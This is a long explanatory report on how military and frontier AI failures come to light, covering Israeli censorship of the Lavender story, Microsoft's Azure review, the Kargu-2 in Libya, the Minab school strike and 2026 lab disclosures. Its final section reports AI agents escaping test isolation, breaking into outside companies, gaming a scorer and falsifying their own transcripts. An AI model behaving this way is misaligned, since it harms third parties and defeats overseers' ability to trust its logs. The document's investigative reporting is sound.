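The army that the Lavender article criticised had to review it before publication. Israeli law requires news organisations to submit articles on "security issues" to a military censor, who can delete passages or ban the article. The press freedom group CPJ (2025) traces the institution to British colonial rule.

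+972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025) gives the censor's figures for 2024. Israeli outlets submitted 20,770 items, and the censor banned 1,635 and cut parts of another 6,265, intervening in 38% of cases. In 2025 it banned 753 items and cut parts of 4,974, fewer than in 2024 but still about twice the yearly averages for 2011 to 2023, according to a translated article published by Université populaire de Toulouse (2026). Outlets are not allowed to tell readers that the censor has changed an article.

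Abraham says that an officer from the censor's office goes through the article by phone, paragraph by paragraph, and tells the editor what to delete. The office sends nothing in writing. To work around the censor, Abraham and his colleagues interview more people than they need, so that they can still publish if a few testimonies are removed. They also search obscure Hebrew publications for earlier mentions of the same facts, because the censor finds it harder to forbid something already in print. If the censor removes too much, they drop the story.

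Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN that self-censorship does more damage, because reporters don't investigate subjects they expect the censor to ban. He also said that in January 2024 the censor made trouble for an article about bombs that released lethal gas into tunnels, but later allowed a much more detailed version, after the public learned that the gas had also killed Israeli hostages.

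The censor's approval of the Lavender article doesn't confirm what the officers said, because the censor's job is to protect secrets, not to check facts. Readers also can't know whether the original draft contained more. Abraham thinks the reality is generally worse than what he publishes, but he calls this an intuition, and the law would forbid him to support it by describing anything the censor had cut.

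The rules apply to reports of failed weapons. Columbia Journalism Review reported that during the 2026 war with Iran, the head of the censor's unit told journalists to submit reporting on a long list of subjects, including the use of classified weaponry and "operational vulnerabilities in defense and offense". Those subjects would surely include an AI system that picked the wrong targets. American officials can also classify such a flaw, but they can't require a newspaper to show them an article before publishing it.

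### Why a foreign newspaper helped

Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian before publication. A newspaper in London doesn't need the Israeli censor's approval for what it prints there. In 2025 the censor asked Israel's attorney general to investigate journalists who had allegedly given restricted information to foreign outlets, but the attorney general refused. There is no public evidence that anyone used the Guardian to avoid the censor for the Lavender story.

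The partnership also brought attention. The military addressed its most detailed answer to the Guardian, and Abraham has noticed that Israeli media often ignore his findings until a large foreign outlet carries them. Even then, much of the Israeli coverage of Lavender expressed admiration for the technology. The Guardian did not add independent witnesses. Both outlets relied on the same six officers, though readers who saw the story in both places may have thought that each newsroom had discovered it separately.

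### Microsoft's investigation

The Israeli army could dismiss the officers' accounts without letting anyone inspect its systems. Later reports about the army's use of Microsoft's technology had more effect, because Microsoft had its own records and had to answer to customers, employees and investors.

SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit* summarises 2025 reports by the Associated Press and the Guardian that Israel's defence ministry relied on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems linked to airstrikes. In May that year Microsoft replied that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

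On 6 August the Guardian, +972 and Local Call alleged more specifically that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was keeping a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to Capital Brief, the recordings had helped the unit choose bombing targets. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by a law firm, Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. The company noted that its standard terms forbid customers from using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians.

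On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of the ministry. Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* named the article as the reason for the review. The company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A Reuters report, carried by Dawn as *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025), called the evidence preliminary. Microsoft continued to provide the ministry with cybersecurity services.

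Smith wrote that Microsoft does not read its customers' content in this kind of review, so the investigators worked from the company's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. From these they could learn how much storage the ministry bought, where it was and which services it used, but not what was in the recordings or whether a particular recording led to an airstrike. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not get.

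This case weakens the hope that suppliers will reveal military AI failures. Microsoft had sold the service, but its first review in May found nothing, and it acted only after journalists told it where to look. It then confirmed that a customer had breached its terms, not that the service had malfunctioned. Azure had presumably done what Unit 8200 wanted. Nothing Microsoft published shows whether the AI services translated a conversation correctly or matched it to the right person, although either mistake could have put someone on a target list.

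The outside investigation had ended by June 2026. Microsoft then announced stricter human-rights checks on military and security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to Adelson (2026) in the Israeli news site ynet. Fialkov (2026), in the Israeli trade magazine People and Computers, adds that the company also tightened its supervision of defence contracts. The employee channels could be useful, since an engineer who supports a military customer may notice a problem long before a journalist does. But the reports go to Microsoft's management, which can keep the matter private.

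Withdrawing a service can also affect evidence. In October 2026 The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were complicating an American prosecution of a Gazan accused of joining the attack of 7 October 2023. He had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. Investigators trying to trace a targeting mistake to a stored phone call could face the same difficulty, so a supplier that cuts off a military customer should make sure somebody preserves the records.

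### The Kargu-2 in Libya

A few sentences in a 548-page report on Libya became news around the world. Six experts who monitored the United Nations (UN) arms embargo on the country wrote the report. Their report, UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), listed illegal shipments of weapons by many governments and companies, including Turkey's supply of the Kargu-2, a small drone made by the Turkish company STM. The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, which can circle over an area until it has a target, then dive at it and explode.

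The experts mentioned the Kargu-2 when describing the fighting in 2020. With Turkish help, forces allied to the government in Tripoli had driven back those of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The report states that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions. It adds that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and calls this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

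The report makes a strong statement about what the weapons could do but is much less clear about what any Kargu-2 did. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out a given attack. A weapon that needs no data link might search for a target by itself or fly to one that an operator had picked before launch. The report does not say that a Kargu-2 chose its own target, and it gives no date, place or victim for an attack by one.

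The United Nations report also does not say that a Kargu-2 killed anybody, though people may well have died in the attacks on the convoys. In the report's next paragraph, "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which drones and autonomous weapons were destroying, but a hurried reader could take the phrase to mean dead soldiers.

The evidence for the passage is also thin compared with the experts' evidence of smuggling. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried weapons to Tripoli, they used gaps in its tracking signal, a fuel receipt from the port, the testimony of three crew members and photographs of guns on its deck. For the Kargu-2, they provided an infographic and a footnote that covers the whole account of the fighting. The footnote lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published articles, the experts' own analysis and social media commentary,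 but does not indicate which of these supports the sentences about autonomy.

This imbalance makes sense given the experts' task. Turkey broke the embargo by sending the drone, regardless of how its operators used it, so the experts did not need to establish whether it had ever attacked without human control.

### How the headlines grew

The first news stories had the same focus as the report. Al Jazeera's *Libya arms embargo ‘totally ineffective’*, published the day after the report came out in March 2021, led with the embargo and the foreign governments that had ignored it. European Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts criticise effectiveness of Libya arms embargo & sanctions* (2021) did the same a week later.

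News coverage focused on the Kargu-2 about ten weeks after the report's publication. At the end of May, New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time. The New York Post reported in its headline that a killer drone had hunted down a human target without being told to. On 1 June, the American broadcaster NPR wrote that the report suggested Libya had seen the first battlefield killing by an autonomous drone. These outlets could go further than the experts had without a new source, by reading "programmed to attack" as a description of an actual attack and then assuming that the attack had killed someone.

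The experts were partly responsible for this because they called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, a term that campaigners and diplomats had argued about for years. Journalists who wrote "may have" drew a reasonable inference from an ambiguous passage. The mistake was to treat the passage as the finding of an investigation into autonomy, because the experts had not carried one out.

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, responded in June 2021, telling the business newspaper Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had good commercial reasons to deny that its product was out of control, but it had no record of playing down the drone's abilities, since it had advertised the Kargu's image processing and machine learning.

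The chief executive's answer fits two ways of using the drone. An operator might push the button after choosing a particular truck on a screen, or might push it to let the drone attack whatever truck it found. The second would also fit the UN report. To find out which happened in Libya, an investigator would need the operators' testimony or the drones' settings and flight records. Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was there, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys any data stored on board.

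## The strike on the school at Minab, 2026

Outsiders soon knew much more about the attack at Minab, in southern Iran, than the United Nations experts had established about the Kargu-2. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Within two weeks, journalists reported that the United States had hit the school by mistake. The Pentagon was using Maven to help choose targets that day, so many people asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published its inquiry, and outsiders could not answer that question.

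### The first two weeks

News of the deaths spread almost at once. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The first posts on social media appeared shortly after 11:30, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

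The military also learned the cause quickly. Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in DeCamp's (2026) Antiwar.com article, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which also indicated that the strike was American. CNN reporter Zachary Cohen disclosed this in July in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

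President Trump at first publicly blamed Iran, according to Raw Story's *Ex-senior official suspects Trump to 'bury horrific' incident that killed children*. His claim became hard to sustain once it was clear that the weapon was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile.

By 11 March, 11 days after the strike, officials had begun to leak the preliminary findings of a military investigation. The New York Times (2026) reported that the investigators had already examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame for the mistake.

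The White House responded that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians" (Michigan Public, 2026). That denial of intent is compatible with a mistaken strike. On 13 March Hegseth confirmed that the military had opened a full investigation but said he would not let leaks "force our hand" (The New Republic, *Hegseth Quietly Admits U.S. Might Be Behind Iran Girls’ School Strike*, 2026).

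### What outsiders could see

Journalists and researchers could investigate the strike without waiting for the leaks, because open-source investigation relies on material that anyone can obtain. The American broadcaster NPR was the first news organisation to report that the school appeared to have been hit in an attack with precision weapons. This mattered because precision weapons, unlike stray rockets, go where somebody has aimed them.

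The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The Washington Post and outside experts compared satellite images from different years to find out when the two had become separate. Their analysis, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 11 March, dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022, new walls divided what is now a medical clinic from the buildings around it.

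Anyone with an internet connection could therefore have seen signs of a school about nine years before the strike. The Post needed no secret documents to find this strong evidence that the military's checks had failed. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor.

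The physical facts of the attack were harder to settle. Several survivors and a Red Crescent doctor described two missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three. In July The Philadelphia Inquirer published a reconstruction based on videos, human-rights reports and interviews inside and outside Iran. It still listed the number of munitions among the unknowns, which it blamed on both the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's political use of the attack.

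In July, Trump also told Fox News that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated", but he gave no evidence. In the same interview, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. Investigators can answer such doubts by comparing images from several independent sources, but this takes much longer than raising the doubts.

### Counting the dead

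The death toll changed repeatedly, and news reports still give different figures. Airwars collected most of these:

| Source | Date | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | 28 February | 51 students |
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 students |
| Iranian state media | Before April | 168 people |
| Prosecutor of Minab | 9 April | 156, including 120 students |
| Airwars | 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children |

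The prosecutor's figure corrected the earlier total of 168 and includes an unborn child. Cohen, however, gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. Someone may have mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of children, which would help explain why some American reports put the toll at about 180.

Airwars adds a death from an official list to its minimum count only after it finds an independent source. At first it could confirm 152 deaths, 117 of them children. Its researchers worked through dozens of sources and reconstructed family trees, and by October they had 157 names, including those of 123 children, all 13 or younger. Bloomberg also counted 123 children, according to DeCamp.

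None of these figures comes from the United States. According to Airwars, as of June the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

### Why the school was still a target

In 2019, an American analyst noticed that a building in Minab, which the United States had classified as a naval facility, had changed, and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises this account from the Los Angeles Times.

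The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. A public GAO audit had identified long-standing deficiencies as early as 2020, about six years before the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees both systems, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

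CNN reported a different failure. Its sources said that the databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" at the start of the war.

If both reports are right, the commanders knew that their information was old but never saw the note about the school. The note was lost because of a broken connection between computers, whereas someone decided to bypass a warning. Senator Tim Kaine conflated the two failures in his July letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026), asking why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", although the Los Angeles Times had reported that they never reached the commanders.

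Old pictures also don't fully explain the strike, and the larger problem may have been that people kept trusting the old classification. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then, according to the Post's analysis, the school had had its own entrances for at least three years and a play area for about two. An analyst looking closely at a 2019 picture could have noticed these features, and one analyst apparently did.

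Central Command could also have ordered target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

### The unreleased inquiry

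The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Officials and news organisations have described its progress in conflicting ways. The statements in this table come from Cohen, DeCamp, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WOKV, an article on Reader Supported News and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026):

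| Date in 2026 | Who | Status of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| April | Investigator, according to members of Congress | First version submitted to Central Command |
| 19 May | Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command | "Coming to an end" |
| June | Associated Press | Believed complete since May |
| June | Trump | Report could be public the next day |
| July | A Pentagon official | "Ongoing" |
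| 15 October | Officials, through Bloomberg | All but complete for several months |
| 20 October | Hegseth | Continuing, with results to follow in time |

An American official told CNN that the delay after April occurred because the failures went back years, involved several layers of mistakes and needed further examination. This is plausible, given the 2019 note and the unconnected databases, but it is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that the work had been nearly finished for months. It also does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish an interim account.

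CNN's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment either, although commanders almost always order it promptly after a noteworthy strike. The first two stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, study all the relevant images and intelligence. An official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, but one of the sources said that the two could have run at the same time.

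The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, DIA had completed a third-stage assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, which contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the country's nuclear capabilities. CNN reported the assessment, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said leaders did not want this to happen again. If that is true, a leak about one set of strikes made officials less willing to order the analysis of another. That is worse for the public than secrecy, because a later inquiry could still declassify a secret assessment.

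The investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Central Command "locked down" the testimony and let only a handful of officers read it, according to CNN's sources. Commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran might have learned from the testimony how to avoid the same mistake.

### Pressure from Congress

In March more than 120 Democrats in Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how extensively AI was used in the strikes and whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a war crime. In June senators used the annual defence bill to tie some of Hegseth's travel money to the delivery of overdue material, including the Minab investigation.

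By early July, 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) had described the administration as silent. On 13 July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the full, unredacted investigation for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), set a deadline of 20 July. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand the same day it was made.

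Kaine followed with a more specific letter on 24 July. He asked what procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, what happens after they report one, and who still had to approve the report. He wanted answers by 14 August. The questions are useful because the answers would apply to every target in the database, and the Pentagon could probably give some of them without revealing anything about the strike.

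Both deadlines passed without a public report. The letters came from members of the minority party, which could not call hearings or issue subpoenas by itself. In a later statement on the Pentagon's annual count of civilian casualties, Senator Reed's office complained that the department "still has not submitted a separate accounting" for Minab.

On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told colleagues the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections. According to DeCamp's summary of that article, the report found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an overreliance on AI" had contributed to the attack.

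The report seems not to have been released by early December, a month after the elections. The vote may have been one reason for the delay, but it cannot be the only one if the report was still unpublished by then. According to the June article on Reader Supported News, officials had also considered classifying the report, which would greatly restrict access to it.

The Democrats won control of both chambers and promised to investigate Hegseth (Stewart 2026, *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war*). Some members wanted to remove him sooner. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who had filed articles of impeachment in April, told The Intercept that the bombing of the school was one of her reasons (Turse 2026, *Impeachment Vote Looms for Hegseth*). On 10 November the House, still under Republican control, blocked a newer set of articles by voting 211 to 204 to send them to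 a committee (Kime 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*).

An impeachment would have concerned Hegseth's conduct and might have revealed little about software. A committee investigation in 2027 is more likely to produce the evidence, because the committee's new majority will be able to subpoena the report. A House committee obtained the Army's secret assessments of the Patriot in a similar way.

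### Whether AI contributed

The argument about AI at Minab mixes three claims. AI might have picked out the school as a military site. It might have passed on or ranked an entry that people had got wrong years earlier. Or officers might have trusted the software to catch mistakes and checked too little themselves.

Albergotti's article of 18 March is the best public argument against the idea that AI selected the site. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They thought the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one the military selects in advance, and that it had probably been on a list compiled over decades and reviewed by military lawyers. They said the military mainly used AI at the time to identify unknown or moving targets. People would have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed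 something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision program to compare images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison.

Later reports about the 2019 note and the old database fit this account well. They make it unlikely that AI mistook the school for a naval facility, because the United States had already classified the building as one before 2019. Maven's reported 60% accuracy at recognising objects in images is therefore of little relevance here.

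But much of what Albergotti's sources described was how the military usually works, and they spoke less than three weeks after the strike. Albergotti wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's later report of a warning that the information was outdated weakens that point. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That may be true of a program asked to search for schools, but it does not show how anyone used Maven that day.

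Software may have passed on the old mistake. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Whether Maven drew on the official database and proposed the compound has not been made public. If it did, it would have carried an old human error into a new list of top-priority targets.

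Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used within Maven. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in target selection. The accounts may differ partly in wording, because an analyst could turn a "point of interest" into a target with little further work.

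Bloomberg's description of the inquiry supports the idea that people trusted the software too much. Its sources knew about the findings, and Albergotti's do not seem to have. Still, the public has only the phrase "overreliance on AI" and no account of what the staff did. They might have assumed that Maven would flag old data, accepted its ranking of targets without opening the file behind each one, or had too many proposals to examine them all, and each problem would need a different remedy.

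Albergotti's headline blames humans, "not AI". Both accounts could be correct, because relying too heavily on software is also a human error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Maven's founding director, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", and told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The military's general defence was that AI assists the people who make the decisions. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that it "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* quotes him and adds that humans still pulled the trigger. They probably did, but a person can approve a target without checking it. An Israeli officer who used Lavender described spending about 20 seconds on each name. The time available at Minab is unknown.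 A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers would have worked at once, and they would have prepared some targets long before.

*The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports a March interview in which Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. If the software helped drive the campaign, its part in the campaign's worst known mistake should be explained just as publicly.

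Such an account would require internal records. The database entry would show when someone last updated it and whether it carried a warning. If Maven kept detailed enough logs, they would show whether the software proposed or ranked the compound, which data it used, and whether the warning appeared on the officer's screen. They might also show who opened the file and for how long. The interviews could reveal what the officers expected the software to do. The full report may contain all this, or only a general finding about reliance on AI.

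No public evidence suggests that Maven or Claude misbehaved at Minab by acting against its instructions. Passing on a wrong entry does not count as misbehaviour. Whether Maven failed in the wider sense depends on what its users had been told it would do. If they had been told it would flag outdated intelligence and it did not, it failed. If nobody had promised this, the software may have worked as intended while the people and databases around it failed.

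### The staff who investigate civilian deaths

The Pentagon had a programme for investigating and preventing mistakes of this kind. In 2018 Congress required it to develop a policy on civilian harm. According to Just Security, the Pentagon published a plan for military-wide reforms in 2022, after damaging press reports about strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The programme included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

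Hegseth scaled the work back soon after taking office in 2025. He has said that "stupid rules of engagement" interfere with winning. Reed accuses him of having "gutted" the centre and pushed out senior military lawyers who advise commanders on the laws of war. A civilian-harm team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, according to an official quoted by The Intercept (2026).

The cuts cannot fully explain the strike at Minab, because the wrong entry dates from before 2019 and went uncorrected while the programme was growing. A larger team might have found the school before the strike, but nobody can show that it would have.

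The effect on evidence is clearer. In May, Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war. If only one munition in 1,000 had hit something it should not have, there would be about 14 cases to investigate. An official told The Intercept that there were hundreds of cases, and that Central Command's one remaining specialist was still working on those from the 2025 campaign in Yemen.

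The strike on the school at Minab was investigated after it had killed more than 100 children and people around the world had seen the pictures. If Maven also helped send a missile to the wrong house and one family was killed, probably nobody has examined the logs.

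## AI that breaks its instructions: a false report in 2023 and company disclosures in 2026

The best-known story of a military AI acting against its instructions, reported in 2023, describes an event that never happened. In 2026 several companies' AI models broke into outsiders' computers during tests, and the companies admitted it. Some of these companies also supply the Pentagon, but they would find it much harder to notice or disclose the same behaviour on a military network.

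### The drone story of 2023

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on the future of air and space combat. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised the event, with the section on Hamilton's talk headed "Is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films (Fear of Landing, *Be Nice to Your Drone*, 2023).

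Willison (2023) copied the summary's main passage to his blog. It describes "one simulated test" in which a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, while a human made the final decision on each attack. According to the passage, training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites. When the human refused permission, the drone treated the refusal as an obstacle and attacked its operator. The summary quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "killed the operator."

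On 1 June the trade site DroneXL (2023) reported this as a recent US military simulation, citing "official statements". Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* said the Air Force had had its own "Terminator movie moment". Both articles traced the story to the London conference.

Hamilton then told the society that he had been describing a thought experiment that originated outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in the correction, which Daily Kos reproduces in *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. The Air Force also denied that the test took place, according to Business2Community. By 3 June the press was reporting that Hamilton "misspoke", as an article kept by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre shows. The correction came about ten days after the talk and about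 two days after the headlines.

The story itself gave readers reason to doubt it, because a simulated drone can attack its operator only if a programmer has included the operator as a possible target, which would be odd in a test of attacks on missile sites. The summary also gave no date or place for the test and did not name the unit or the program. This was a weaker clue, because General Simpson's account of the missile-recognition program in 2021 lacked the same details, and there is no sign that it was false. The number of articles was not evidence either way, since they were all based on one talk, much as the Libya headlines were all based on one paragraph.

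None of this would have settled the matter. Hamilton's job was one in which he would know about such a test, and he had apparently described it in the past tense to a room that included journalists. The only reliable check was to ask him or the Air Force before publishing. When news of a failure comes from a conference talk, its accuracy depends on how carefully the speaker worded it. Hamilton was available and willing to correct his wording, but a reporter who hears a similar story about a classified program may get no answer.

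Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. Three years later, AI agents tried to get around the people and software judging their work.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and data.

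Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the attack, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company's monitoring had detected the intrusion, and its staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but did not know whose model it was.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its own models were the source. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests. On 20 July they sent Hugging Face stolen credentials they had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI's server name had also turned up in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI (2026) named its models as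 the source on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving one another messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using such a board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down and applied fixes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

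OpenAI says the leaders handling incidents did not realize at the time that the message board was significant. It admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The records had existed for about seven weeks before anyone outside the company heard of a problem. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of it.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives outside OpenAI wanted the company to release more details, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report. It also let in two investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which METR had engaged for the work.

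METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, after the investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

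A log is much less useful as evidence if the AI it describes can alter it. Many agents wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent at some point succeeded in making the record show a different command from the one it had run. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale.

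METR disclosed the limits of its access. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. It allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to run its analysis. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report points out. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

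METR's remit did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the explanation of why staff let the tests continue in June comes only from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July its staff began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

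In each case Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told Claude that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In July Anthropic therefore regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It explained that Claude had attacked real companies because it thought they were part of the exercise.

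On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thought its staff had been wrong to accept what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Staff had since restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript and added stronger hints that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever let them continue.

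The verdict on the same transcripts changed between July and September, from something close to an accident to misbehaviour. An investigator with only a summary of the transcripts, or only a week to read them, would probably have stopped at the first explanation. Software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

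Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff came across the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

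### Meta, Google and a shared contractor

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that also tests models for other AI developers. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had unintentionally left internet access open in some test environments. It says it notified the relevant developers in late July.

Meta and Google confirmed their incidents only when journalists had the story. The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems, and Meta then confirmed it. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) dates the report to Thursday 6 August, but *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) carried Meta's confirmation on Wednesday 5 August. Meta promised to give a full account once it had the facts. Huo (2026) called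 Meta's first statement brief and vague in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

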